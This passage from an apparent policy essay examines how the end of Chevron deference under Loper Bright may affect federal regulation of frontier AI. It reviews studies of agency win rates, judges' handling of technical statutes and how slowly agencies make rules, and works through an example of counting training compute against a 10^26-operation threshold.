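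Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested at the argument how such a rule might work, using Kagan's question about whether a new product to promote healthy cholesterol levels was a drug or a dietary supplement. Perhaps a court should define those terms, she said, and the agency should decide which one fits the product. Martinez broadly agreed, as long as courts kept control of the legal part. For AI, a court might decide whether "release" can include use inside a company, and the agency might decide whether a particular trial with customers counts as a release.

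The division is not clear-cut because, as Kagan pointed out in her dissent, a term often gets its meaning from such applications. When the Court deferred to the labour board in a 1944 case about whether newsboys were "employees", it also deferred on what "employee" meant. An agency that ruled on fifty customer trials would likewise have largely defined "release". The justices did not resolve this problem in the 2026 gas furnace case.

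Under Skidmore, an agency has to persuade a judge who may not follow its technical argument. The New Lines Institute sees this as the main danger for AI rules. RealClearPolicy's later commentary, *AI Tools for an Overburdened Regulatory System* (2026), likewise says that courts must now interpret complex regulatory schemes, sometimes without the necessary time or subject knowledge, and proposes AI tools for some of the preliminary work. Finding out how often judges get technical matters wrong would require examining court records.

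### An agency with the staff, the mandate and the will

In Kagan's hypothetical, Congress had already passed an AI law and chosen an agency to run it, but New Lines Institute reported in 2024 that no federal agency had specific authority over AI. Murdick and Daniels urged agencies to admit that they were short of skilled people, expertise and facilities for testing models. An agency with those shortages may know more about AI than a judge does but still not know enough to write a good rule for frontier models, and it may have other priorities.

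This weakens the argument considerably. If Congress passes the law Kagan imagined, it can grant the discretion explicitly, and agencies will need Chevron less. Without such a law, agencies have to rely on old statutes, and it is harder to believe that the Congresses that passed them wanted agencies to settle questions about AI.

Still, some regulators have both a mandate and experts, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. The case for latitude is more convincing there than for frontier models, over which no agency clearly has a general mandate.

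### Latitude to loosen the rules

Chevron began as a victory for weaker regulation because the plant-wide definition it upheld let some factories avoid needing a permit. Justice Gorsuch's mother ran the EPA when it adopted that definition, as Martinez remarked at oral argument. Amon notes that conservatives first used the doctrine to deregulate, and that it only later came to support the regulatory state.

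Gorsuch complained to Martinez that the Court had deferred to one administration's reading on broadband, the next administration had adopted the opposite rule, and the one after that had moved back towards the first. An AI agency with the same freedom could decide under one President that "release" includes internal use and under the next that it means only public sale. Under *Loper Bright*, a court that had settled on the broader meaning would hold both administrations to it.

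Kagan would defend the reversal as democratic. That is a respectable argument for the agency's right to choose, but it doesn't show that the choice will reduce risk. Anyone who wants agencies to have latitude because frontier models might cause mass casualties must accept that officials who think the danger is exaggerated will have the same latitude.

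## The view that the deference rule changes little, and the court record

Some legal scholars doubt that *Chevron* protected agencies, which both supporters and critics of *Loper Bright* assume it did. If agencies won about as often without *Chevron* as with it, a future AI regulator has lost little, and any caution of the kind Bullock predicted would come from an exaggerated fear of the courts.

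### Why judges might defer anyway

*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. An appellate judge is a generalist with a few law clerks, most of them recent graduates, and the federal appeals courts had about 40,000 cases in 2024. In most disputes over a regulation, it is easiest to side with the agency, which has a detailed record and competent lawyers. A judge may call this deference, respect or weight, or may claim to have reviewed the question afresh and reached the same answer.

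*Chevron* itself may be an example. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the first page of the draft opinion. Merrill, who studied the justices' papers, thinks Blackmun may have been relieved that he didn't have to deal any further with a complicated case.

Stiglitz argues that in the few cases judges care enough about to put effort into, the deference rule rarely stops them from reaching the result they want. Under *Chevron*, a judge who disliked an agency's reading could find the statute clear at step one and never reach the question of deference. Now the judge only has to disagree with the agency. Stiglitz therefore expects courts to keep deferring in most cases, with "judicial sniping" in the rest, much as they did before 2024. He also notes that appeals courts had been citing *Chevron* less and less for at least ten years before the Supreme Court overruled it.

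*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) describes an emerging consensus that the *Loper Bright* ruling has changed courts' rhetoric more than their results, and links to work by Cary Coglianese and Daniel Walters, among others.

The workload explanation is still a hypothesis. If it is right, agencies should lose more often when judges get more help. Congress gave each appellate judge a law clerk in 1930 and increased the number of appellate judgeships by about 35% in 1978. Stiglitz proposes both events as tests but reports no results. His evidence concerns the other half of the argument, that agencies' success in court does not vary with the deference rule.

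### Win rates while Chevron was in force

The best evidence that *Chevron* mattered comes from Barnett and Walker (2017). *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* examined published federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited *Chevron*, and found 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes in 1,327 of them. Research assistants recorded which standard the court applied and whether it accepted the agency's reading. Barnett and Walker then reviewed every decision.

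| Standard the court applied | Share of interpretations | Agency win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron deference | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| Court declined to choose a standard | 6.9% | 66.4% |
| Skidmore respect | 10.8% | 56.0% |
| De novo review | 7.5% | 38.5% |
| All interpretations | 100% | 71.4% |

An agency was thus twice as likely to win under Chevron as under de novo review. When courts applied Chevron, they resolved 30% of the interpretations at step one, and agencies won 39% of those. The other 70% went to step two, where agencies won 93.8%. The step-one win rate nearly matches the de novo rate, as one would expect if judges were doing much the same thing in both.

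The gap varied between courts. In the Sixth Circuit, agencies won almost fifty percentage points more often with Chevron than without it, while in the Eighth the difference was less than five. An earlier study of the Supreme Court by William Eskridge and Lauren Baer found win rates of 76.2% under Chevron, 73.5% under Skidmore and 66% under de novo review. Barnett and Walker suggest that Chevron may have mattered in the lower courts but had little effect on the justices.

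These gaps do not measure *Chevron*'s effect, as Barnett and Walker acknowledge. Judges had some choice of standard, and a judge who meant to reject the agency's reading could withhold deference or leave *Chevron* out of the opinion. In an extreme scenario that Stiglitz describes, judges cite *Chevron* only when they agree with the agency. Agencies would then win every case that cites *Chevron*, even if the doctrine had no effect.

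The cases also differed in how agencies had adopted their interpretations. Courts applied Chevron to 91.9% of interpretations from notice-and-comment rulemaking, but to only 44.8% of those adopted informally. It is fairer to compare only the notice-and-comment interpretations, where agencies won 74.4% of disputes under Chevron and 54.3% without it. Procedure alone cannot explain that twenty-point gap, though the second figure comes from only about 46 interpretations, and courts may have withheld Chevron from the weaker ones.

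Stiglitz trained a language model to search about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeals courts for those in which a court reviewed an agency's reading of a statute, rather than choosing cases by what they cited. The model identified about 28,000 such decisions between 1875 and 2020. Law students at Cornell labelled several hundred cases as wins or losses for the agency, and Stiglitz used their labels to train a second model, which classified the rest from computer-written summaries. In tests, the second model matched the students' labels 84% of the time.

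Agencies won about 60% of their appellate cases in each of three periods: before 1937, when courts mostly decided legal questions for themselves; from then until 1984, when they deferred some of the time; and under *Chevron*. Because averages over such long periods mix different statutes, agencies and judges, Stiglitz also compared win rates before and after each change, using windows of five to forty years on either side. Some tests adjusted for the judge and agency involved. With a five-year window and both adjustments, agencies' win rate rose by 0.4 percentage points after *Chevron*. All but one of his appellate estimates for 1984 were precise enough to rule out an effect of five points or more, the average difference between two randomly chosen circuits.

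Chevron's apparent effect depends on which years one compares. In an older study of appellate review of all kinds of agency action, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that courts affirmed 76% of the actions they reviewed in 1984, the year Chevron was decided, and 81% in 1985. By 1988 the rate was back to 76%.

Mistakes by Stiglitz's second model would make real differences look smaller. If it mislabelled 16% of wins and 16% of losses, a true rise of ten points would appear as about seven. Errors at that rate could not reduce a twenty-point effect to 0.4 points.

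A more serious limit for predicting the effects of *Loper Bright* is that Stiglitz studied the adoption of *Chevron*, not its removal. Courts already deferred some of the time before 1984, so adopting *Chevron* was a smaller change than moving from *Chevron* to de novo review. The change around 1937, when courts began to defer more often on legal questions, is a closer parallel in reverse. Stiglitz found no consistent effect in the appeals courts then either, but those estimates were less precise, and most could rule out only effects of twelve points or more.

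### How bolder rules can hide the effect

A flat win rate does not prove that the deference rule was irrelevant, because agencies may adjust their rules to it.

Suppose an agency can issue a modest rule or a bold one, and values the bold one 1.5 times as much. Without deference, courts would uphold 70% of modest rules and 40% of bold ones. The modest rule has the higher expected value (0.7 versus 0.6), so the agency issues modest rules and wins 70% of its cases. With deference, courts would uphold 90% of modest rules and 70% of bold ones. The bold rule now has the higher expected value (1.05 versus 0.9), so the agency switches to bold rules and still wins 70% of its cases.

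Companies now have to obey bolder rules, even though a researcher who counted wins would find no change. Of every hundred such rules, the courts uphold thirty that they would otherwise have struck down.

This possibility weakens every before-and-after comparison, whether the courts have become more deferential or less. Walker surveyed 128 officials who draft rules and, according to Barnett and Walker, found some support for the idea that agencies interpret statutes more aggressively when they are confident of Chevron deference.

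Stiglitz replies that agencies should not use up all the benefit in this way. In his model, readings of a statute range from 0 (least bold) to 1 (boldest). Each judge accepts readings up to a personal limit, and in the simplest case those limits are spread evenly along the scale. The court then upholds a reading at point *x* with probability 1 − *x*. An agency that wants to be bold but gains nothing from a rejected reading will maximise *x*(1 − *x*), so it chooses 0.5 and wins half its cases.

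If deference raises every judge's limit by 0.2, an agency that keeps the same reading will win 70% of the time. But it does better by choosing 0.6, which maximises *x*(1.2 − *x*), and winning 60% of the time. The agency uses half the benefit to adopt a bolder reading and half to win more often, so its win rate rises by ten points instead of twenty.

If agencies behave like this, a large effect of deference should have shown up in the data, and Stiglitz did not find one. That is a reasonable argument against a large effect, but it depends on what agencies want. Stiglitz accepts that an agency with a strong mission may use more of the benefit of deference to adopt bolder readings of the law. The EPA, for instance, might think half-measures on climate change are useless. An agency that believed frontier models could cause mass casualties might think the same of weak testing rules. Stiglitz concedes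 that he cannot dismiss this objection, because nobody can measure how bold a reading is.

The deference rule may also affect which disputes reach a court. Companies have less reason to sue when they expect the judge to defer, so the agency's safest rules may never appear in the record. A former head of the EPA reported that 80% of its rules over ten years had led to litigation, but research by Coglianese and Walters suggests a lower share. Stiglitz calculates that if a quarter of disputes had stayed out of court before the 1937 change and 40% after it, the true effect could be anywhere from a 14-point fall to an 11-point rise. He doubts that the share changed much around 1984, because his search found 1,710 appellate cases on agencies' readings of statutes in 1983 and 1,942 in 1985.

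### Results since *Loper Bright*

Part of any early fall in agencies' win rates may be temporary, because agencies wrote many of the rules now in court when they still expected Chevron to protect them. In the example of modest and bold rules, if an agency had just issued bold rules when deference ended, its win rate would fall from 70% to 40%, then return to 70% once it went back to modest rules.

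Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, examined the first six months after the ruling. Her data include 111 appeals court decisions that cited the ruling and 121 district court decisions that discussed it seriously. The lower federal courts invalidated new agency rules almost 84% of the time, but they upheld other agency actions, such as orders, more than 60% of the time. Craig thinks courts would probably have overturned many of the rules anyway, though *Loper Bright* made it easier. Several courts reviewed the same Department of Education rule on gender identity, so a single contested rule may account for several losses.

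Goodwin and Holm cover a longer period (the first 14 months) and 91 lower-court cases that substantively applied some part of *Loper Bright*. They count a win for the agency whenever the court accepted its reading of the statute, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
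| Court found the text clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Court found that Congress had granted discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| Court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

(Goodwin and Holm print 19% for the cases with clear text, but four wins in 19 is 21%.) The court considered at least one Skidmore factor in 15 of the 49 cases where it chose the best reading itself. Agencies won eight of those 15, about the same rate as in the other 34.

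Goodwin and Holm advise agencies to argue that their statutes are ambiguous, because agencies do badly when courts find the text clear. But the finding of clarity probably doesn't cause those losses. A judge who thinks a statute plainly rules out the agency's reading will call the text clear, and persuading the judge to call it ambiguous would not help much if the judge still thought the agency was wrong. Likewise, a judge who wants to uphold a rule has a reason to find that Congress granted discretion.

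Under Chevron, courts reached step two in 70% of disputes, and agencies nearly always won there. Agencies also nearly always win when a court finds a grant of discretion, but courts found one in only 18 of the 91 cases. On this early evidence, courts are not using such grants to restore most of what agencies lost, though Merrill had suggested they might.

### The dispute over the 57%

Goodwin's commentary on the study, Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, compares the 57% win rate with about 70% under Chevron. He sees "a significant increase in judicial second-guessing of agencies". Mulvey of Americans for Prosperity Foundation agrees that the rate has fallen and welcomes it. He thinks Chevron encouraged agencies to go beyond their statutes and that courts are now stopping them. Goodwin and Holm liken the 57% to the win rate under Skidmore, which earlier studies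 put between 50% and 60%. Mulvey mistakenly says they liken it to agencies' success before Chevron existed.

Both sides rely on a baseline that is open to question. The best-known Chevron figure, 77.4%, covers only disputes in which a court applied the doctrine. The 71.4% that Barnett and Walker found across all the standards is a closer match for the 91 cases. Measured against that figure, agencies' win rate fell by about 14 points. If the 91 cases were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the fall.

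But Stiglitz, who counted cases whether or not they cited *Chevron*, found that agencies won only about 60% of appellate cases while it was in force, and 57% is only slightly lower. His figure may be somewhat too low, because random labelling errors pull a win rate towards 50%. The 91 cases are also not a random sample, because judges thought *Loper Bright* worth applying in them, and such cases may be harder than average.

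Agencies probably lose somewhat more often than before. The increase could be anywhere from near zero to 15 percentage points, and nobody yet knows how much of it will last.

Even a precise figure for the agencies' overall win rate would not settle the argument between Goodwin and Mulvey, because Mulvey treats every additional loss as a correction and Goodwin treats it as judicial interference. To show that Chevron had let agencies exceed their powers, Mulvey would have to explain why the agency readings that courts now reject were wrong, which he does not do. An overall win rate can also hide a partisan pattern in the rulings.

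### What the figures can say about an AI rule

None of these scholars singles out AI. Immigration accounted for 30.6% of the interpretations in Barnett and Walker's data, followed by the environment with 13.9%. Craig's detailed examples concern sex discrimination in education, telephone subscribers and a law on federal prisons. Goodwin and Holm do not list their cases, but the disputed terms they mention include "offense" and "crime of child abuse".

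Older figures suggest that a rule applying an old statute to language models would have started at a disadvantage even under Chevron. Such a rule would rest on a new interpretation, and courts accepted 65.9% of new interpretations in Barnett and Walker's data, compared with 82.3% of long-standing ones. Results also differed greatly between agencies. Courts applied Chevron to only 36.4% of the Federal Trade Commission's interpretations, though the sample was probably small, so the commission may have lost less in 2024 than its critics or defenders suppose. Craig says one thing to watch is whether courts use *Loper Bright* to limit agencies that apply twentieth-century statutes to twenty-first-century problems.

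Stiglitz's theory is less reassuring about frontier AI than his average results are. A licensing scheme for frontier models would be expensive for a powerful industry and politically divisive, so it is the sort of case on which he expects judges to spend their limited time. It would also probably reach the Supreme Court, where the choice of standard had made less difference and where the justices had stopped applying Chevron years before they overruled it. On his account, judges who opposed such a scheme would have struck it down even under Chevron, and they would probably still uphold a routine rule about the format of incident reports now that Chevron is gone.

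The remaining rules are of middling importance, such as one that extended an existing reporting duty to more developers. A company might well sue over such a rule, but few judges would have strong views on it. Stiglitz would expect the agency to win with or without Chevron deference. Barnett and Walker's results suggest a larger drop in the agency's chances. Their twenty-point gap for notice-and-comment rules is a reasonable upper estimate of that drop, since courts had probably denied Chevron deference to some rules that were already weak.

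## How well judges handle technical statutes

A count of wins and losses does not show whether the judges understood the technology. Renée Landers, a law professor at Suffolk University, suspects that courts are the wrong place for complex scientific questions "because most judges aren't technical experts." John Vecchione, a lawyer for the fishing companies in *Loper Bright*'s companion case, doubts that judges with liberal arts degrees will start telling agencies how DNA works. Reilly and King (2024) quote both in *Post-Chevron era tests courts’ readiness to tackle science*.

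They may disagree less than it seems, because a dispute over a technical rule can involve three tasks. One is finding the facts, such as how far smog drifts from a power station. Another is choosing a policy, such as how much the station's owner should spend on reducing the smog. The third is interpreting the statute, which may contain technical words like "protein". *Loper Bright* changed only how judges review the interpretation. Courts still uphold the facts that an agency finds in a formal hearing, for example, if "substantial evidence" supports them.

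Courts separated these tasks long before *Chevron*. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), the justices accepted an agency's conclusion that a railway that burned coal from several mines was not a "producer" of coal, but they decided for themselves whether "other disposal" of coal included a transaction that did not transfer ownership. The majority in *Loper Bright* attributed the difference to the "producer" question being closely tied to the agency's fact-finding. It also admitted that judges had often failed to draw this line consistently.

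### Mistakes about science

An embarrassing error in *Ohio v. EPA* gave an example to those who doubt that judges can handle technical statutes. On 27 June 2024, the day before *Loper Bright*, the justices voted 5–4 to suspend an EPA plan that required upwind states to cut their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion repeatedly called them nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas. The Court soon corrected the error. The New Republic's *Why the Supreme Court Shouldn't Try to Do the EPA's Job* points out that the justices circulate draft opinions several times, yet neither they nor their clerks seem to have noticed the mistake.

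The wrong name probably made no difference to the outcome. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA's "Good Neighbor" Emissions-Regulation Plan* (2024) quotes the Court's reason, which was that the EPA had not explained why the same measures would remain cost-effective whichever states took part. The Court objected to the agency's reasoning, not its interpretation of the Clean Air Act, so keeping Chevron would not have saved the plan.

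Justice Barrett's dissent raises a more serious worry, that the majority relied on "an alleged procedural error that likely had no impact on the plan" (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court blocks EPA’s ‘Good Neighbor’ air pollution rule*). The justices also acted on their emergency docket, without full briefing (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan*). If Barrett was right, hurried judges misjudged a technical plan even under a test that is supposed to be lenient.

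At a 2006 argument about greenhouse gases, Justice Antonin Scalia confused two layers of the atmosphere. When a lawyer corrected him, Scalia replied, "Troposphere, whatever", and repeated that he was not a scientist. He later voted to accept the EPA's reading of the statute, which the majority rejected. In January 2024 Judge James Cain remarked in a Louisiana case that pollution "doesn't really discriminate based on race". Reilly and King write that he seemed unaware of research showing that people of colour are more likely to breathe harmful air. Cain then barred the EPA from considering racially disparate effects in the state's permitting decisions.

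People often quote Justice Kagan's admission that the justices "are not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet". She made it in February 2023 at the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether a 1996 law protected YouTube from a lawsuit over the videos it recommended. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* shows she was worried about drawing lines between search engines, recommendations and other services, and asked whether Congress should do it instead. She was not asking for deference to an agency. Justice Kavanaugh had a similar concern. Companies had warned that a narrower reading of the law would damage the digital economy, and he said the Court was "not equipped to account for that."

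Howe (2023) reported in *Not, like, the nine greatest experts on the internet* that Justice Barrett suggested the Court might not need to decide the question. In the end, it did not. Dean Ball complains in Hyperdimensional that it is unreasonable for Chief Justice Roberts to claim that courts are good at resolving technical ambiguities when his Court keeps avoiding them in internet cases. That is a fair complaint about delay, but it doesn't show that courts get these questions wrong, and a developer that has to obey a new federal rule can usually get a court decision on it.

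### Reading technical words

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a statute about a machine with little apparent difficulty. A 1991 law restricts calls from autodiallers. It defines an autodialler as equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called", followed by a comma and the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator". The equipment must also be able to dial the numbers. Facebook had texted Noah Duguid about logins to a Facebook account, although he had never had one. Facebook's system stored his number but did not use a number generator. Duguid argued that the words after the comma applied only to "produce", so the law covered a system that merely stored numbers.

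All nine justices ruled for Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion relied on grammar, including the comma, and on the consequences of Duguid's reading, which would have classified almost every modern mobile phone as an autodialler. Congress had worried about machines that dialled emergency lines at random or tied up all of a business's consecutive numbers, and Facebook's login alerts did neither. The decision ended a disagreement among the appeals courts that Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the TCPA’s Definition of Autodialer* (2021) calls contentious.

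The justices in *Facebook v. Duguid* needed to know roughly what a number generator does, but most of their work was ordinary legal reading. Duguid's side, represented by *Black's Law Dictionary* editor Bryan Garner, argued in part that number generators were likely to go out of date quickly. The Court answered that it could not rewrite the law for modern technology. Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* describes the result as a narrow reading tied to equipment that was becoming obsolete. The justices do not seem to have misunderstood the technology, whether or not the result was good policy.

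In his *Loper Bright* concurrence, Gorsuch also cited complicated disputes about Medicare, wetlands and immigration that the Court had decided without Chevron since 2016. He wrote that he knew of no justice who had said deference was necessary to decide them intelligently. These cases show that judges can decide such disputes without deference, but not that they decide them correctly. In the wetlands case, *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), four justices thought the majority had misread the word "adjacent".

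Kagan's "protein" example is harder than the autodialler. She cites a dispute over a Teva drug, in which the question was whether a chain of amino acids must have "a specific, defined sequence" to count as a protein. The Food and Drug Administration said it must, and a federal judge upheld that answer under Chevron in 2020. A dictionary would not have helped much. A chemist could explain what difference a defined sequence makes, but the judge would still have to decide whether Congress cared about that difference.

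Courts had already struggled with the chemistry of Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug, in a patent case. Patent judges regularly interpret technical language, and since 1982 a specialised court, the Federal Circuit, has heard patent appeals from all over the country. Teva's patent described a substance with a certain "molecular weight", but chemists can calculate an average molecular weight in at least three ways. The trial judge heard experts and decided which one a chemist would have understood the patent to mean. The Federal Circuit considered the question afresh and found the patent too unclear to be valid. In *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), the Supreme Court told the Federal Circuit to accept the trial judge's findings about how chemists use the term unless they were clearly wrong, but to decide the legal meaning for itself. The Federal Circuit then ruled against Teva again.

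The patent courts show that judges can learn enough chemistry to identify the right question, but they are weaker evidence that judges will agree on the answer. Patent courts also have advantages that a court reviewing an AI rule would usually lack, such as expert testimony at trial and appellate judges who see patents every month.

None of the people quoted in this dispute offers a count of how often judges get technical statutes wrong. Such a count would be difficult to make because an ambiguous statute has no agreed correct reading, whereas a chemistry textbook can settle the difference between nitrous oxide and nitrogen oxides. Patent law provides a rough substitute. In 2001 Kimberly Moore, a law professor who later joined the Federal Circuit, found that the court rejected the trial judge's interpretation of a patent in about a third of the cases appealed. That figure doesn't measure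 the error rate in all patent cases, since losing parties choose which cases to appeal. Counting these reversals as errors also requires assuming that the Federal Circuit was right whenever it disagreed with the trial judge.

### Two judges on leaded fuel

Two appeals court judges in Washington set out the main positions on how judges should deal with science in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The EPA had ordered that lead in petrol be gradually reduced. The Clean Air Act allowed it to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", but the studies linking lead in exhaust fumes to lead in people's blood were inconclusive. The court upheld the order five to four.

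Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate" judges to weigh scientific evidence. He wanted them to make sure the agency's process let scientists and the public examine and challenge its reasoning. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges must learn as much of the science as they need to tell whether the agency acted rationally. He argued that Congress could give agencies such broad powers only because courts checked how agencies used them.

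Bazelon and Leventhal disagreed about how to review the agency's evidence, but the court also had to decide what "will endanger" meant. Toxicologists could not answer that question for the judges, though the answer largely determined how much toxicological evidence the EPA needed. The EPA would probably lose if it had to prove that lead from exhausts had already made people ill, but it could win on uncertain evidence if it only had to show a significant risk. The majority decided that a significant risk was enough.

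The Supreme Court soon limited Bazelon's approach. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), it overturned one of his decisions on nuclear waste and told judges not to require more procedure than the law does. Judicial review of an agency's reasoning still draws partly on both men's views. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that courts can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record even when they cannot tell whether its decision was correct.

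Chevron extended a similar modesty to the meaning of statutes. During the justices' discussion of the case in 1984, Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, said that "when I get so confused, I go with the agency" (quoted in Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). A confused judge can no longer defer to the agency on what a statute means, but courts still defer on technical predictions. When the nuclear waste dispute returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that buried waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The justices unanimously accepted this assumption, saying that courts should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science" within its own field.

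In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), decided after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court confirmed that courts should defer to agencies on choices a statute leaves to them, such as how far an environmental study should go. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from a remote part of Utah. A lower court said the board should have looked harder at the effects of drilling for the oil and refining it elsewhere, but the justices disagreed. Kavanaugh's majority opinion explained that courts decide for themselves what a statute means but review the agency's choices under it leniently.

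An agency's estimate of the chance that a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon would be a prediction of this kind. *Baltimore Gas* and *Seven County* give the agency a strong argument for lenient review, but *Ohio v. EPA* shows that five justices may still find a gap in its explanation.

### Help for judges

The *Loper Bright* majority argued that judges do not decide technical questions "blindly". The parties know the subject, as do many amici ("friends of the court"), outsiders who file briefs. The amici in *Duguid* included the computer scientist Henning Schulzrinne, a privacy group, the software company Salesforce and 21 members of Congress. Under *Skidmore*, the agency can add its own knowledge. Sohoni notes that this may persuade a court to adopt a reading that a novice looking only at the text would not think of.

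The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and training body, publishes a *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. It introduces judges to subjects such as statistics and epidemiology, mainly to help them decide which expert witnesses a jury should hear. The manual could help a judge follow an argument about how a model learns, but it is not designed to help judges determine what Congress meant by "training". Caputo would also like courts to use AI systems to search long records and identify the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions, though he says such tools would need testing in each field.

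This help is useful only if judges have time to absorb it, and in *Ohio v. EPA* they acted without full briefing. It can also be one-sided, because many of the people who know exactly how developers train frontier models work for those developers. An agency could tell the court when a company's account was incomplete if it had its own engineers, but otherwise it might depend on the same companies for its facts.

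### Counting to 10²⁶

Suppose a statute applies to any "model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations", a threshold the FRONTIER Act also uses. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. A developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some of the text is synthetic (written by another model). The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further to follow instructions.

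Engineers estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and that generating text takes about two. On those assumptions the figures might be:

| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Initial training on 25 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text with a model of 1 trillion parameters | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 10.5 × 10²⁵ |

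If everything counts, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the statute covers the model. The total is 8.5 × 10²⁵ without the synthetic text, or 9.5 × 10²⁵ without the fine-tuning. Either omission takes the model outside the statute. If the developer threw away half of the synthetic text, counting only the half it kept would have the same effect.

Whether "trained using" covers fine-tuning and generating synthetic text is a question of law. A judge might reason that training means adjusting a model's parameters, so fine-tuning counts but generating text does not. The agency could answer that the developer used the text-generating operations to train its model, and that Congress chose a computing threshold as a rough measure of capability, which good synthetic text can increase. Both readings are reasonable. Under Chevron, the agency's reading would probably have survived, but now a judge who prefers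 the narrower one must rule for the developer.

Measuring the number of operations is an engineering question. The developer's records may be incomplete, some of its runs may have failed, and the six-operation rule is only approximate. These details could matter as much as the legal question. If the agency had overestimated the total by 5%, the true figure would be exactly 10²⁶ and the statute would not apply. A court would review the agency's estimate leniently.

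Distillation is harder for both judges and engineers. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", often by training it on text the teacher generated. Say the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion of the teacher's tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1% of the threshold. Including the operations used to generate those tokens brings the total to about 21%. The student crosses the threshold only if the teacher's own training counts as well.

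An engineer could tell the court that learning from a teacher's text is much the same as learning from synthetic text, whatever the developer calls it. If the court counted the teacher's training towards the student's, it would therefore need a reason not to do the same for every other model that learned from the teacher's output. Since some text on the internet now comes from large models, the statute might on that reading cover almost any new language model. A judge could reject that reading for the same reason Sotomayor refused to treat every mobile phone as an autodialler. But leaving the teacher out would let a developer release a small model with many of the teacher's abilities without having to follow the law. Tests can show how many of those abilities the student has, but whether the law should cover it is a policy choice.

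Fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer raises another legal question. A university might take an openly available model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and use another 10²² to adapt it for medical research. If the result is the same "model", the statute covers it. If it is a new model trained with 10²² operations, it falls far below the threshold. An engineer can report how much the parameters changed and whether the model became more dangerous, but neither finding determines what Congress meant by "model".

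Careful drafting can settle some of these questions in advance. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, includes fine-tuning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model when counting the computing power used in training. It does not specify whether to include the computing power used to generate synthetic text.

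## How fast agencies respond to new technologies

Bullock writes that one of the main reasons people give for Chevron is that agencies can respond to change more quickly and flexibly than Congress. Agencies might be faster than Congress and still be too slow, because a rule on frontier models is of little use if it is issued after the models it describes have been replaced.

Any measure of speed also depends on the starting point. The Department of Energy's small-motor rule came four months after it was proposed but eighteen years after the statute.

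### How long a rule takes

In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed 16 significant rules that four agencies finished between 2006 and 2008. The rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) averaged just over one year, the Department of Transportation three, the Environmental Protection Agency five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seven. An SEC rule on online forums for shareholders took eight months, while an FDA rule on drug labels took almost fourteen years. The agencies estimated the starting dates themselves, and GAO acknowledged that 16 rules cannot represent the whole government.

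The consumer group Public Citizen looked at more rules and measured the time from when a rule first appeared in the government's published agenda. By that measure, an "economically significant" rule, roughly one with an annual effect of $100 million or more, took about two and a half years, or almost four at the EPA, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports an average of 4.4 years when the agency also asked for comments before drafting a proposal. Legal Planet points out that the extra stage may not cause the delay, since agencies may use it mainly for difficult rules.

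The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* reports that the median rule took only 13 months and argues that long delays are a problem at particular agencies. The median rule at the agency that runs Medicare took just over a year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration finished four rules in the period studied, and they took an average of ten years from proposal to completion. Industry nearly always strongly resists that agency's rules, and a rule restricting the release of frontier models would probably meet similar resistance.

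Even a small change to a rule can take years if enough people care about it. Caputo describes the EPA's recent revision of its standard for fine particles in the air, which changed a single number. The agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

These figures leave out the rules that agencies never write. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, matched four decades of statutes with the rules several agencies issued under them. Agencies often issued no rule, sometimes even when Congress had ordered one. Orders and deadlines made a rule more likely, but by less than one might expect. *Handmaidens of the Legislature* measured the time from a statute to the agency's first draft rule and found that agencies routinely take years and sometimes decades.

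### The argument over "ossification"

Many administrative lawyers believe that courts, Presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the 1960s and 1970s that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that agencies can no longer issue necessary rules in a reasonable time and so give up on some of them.

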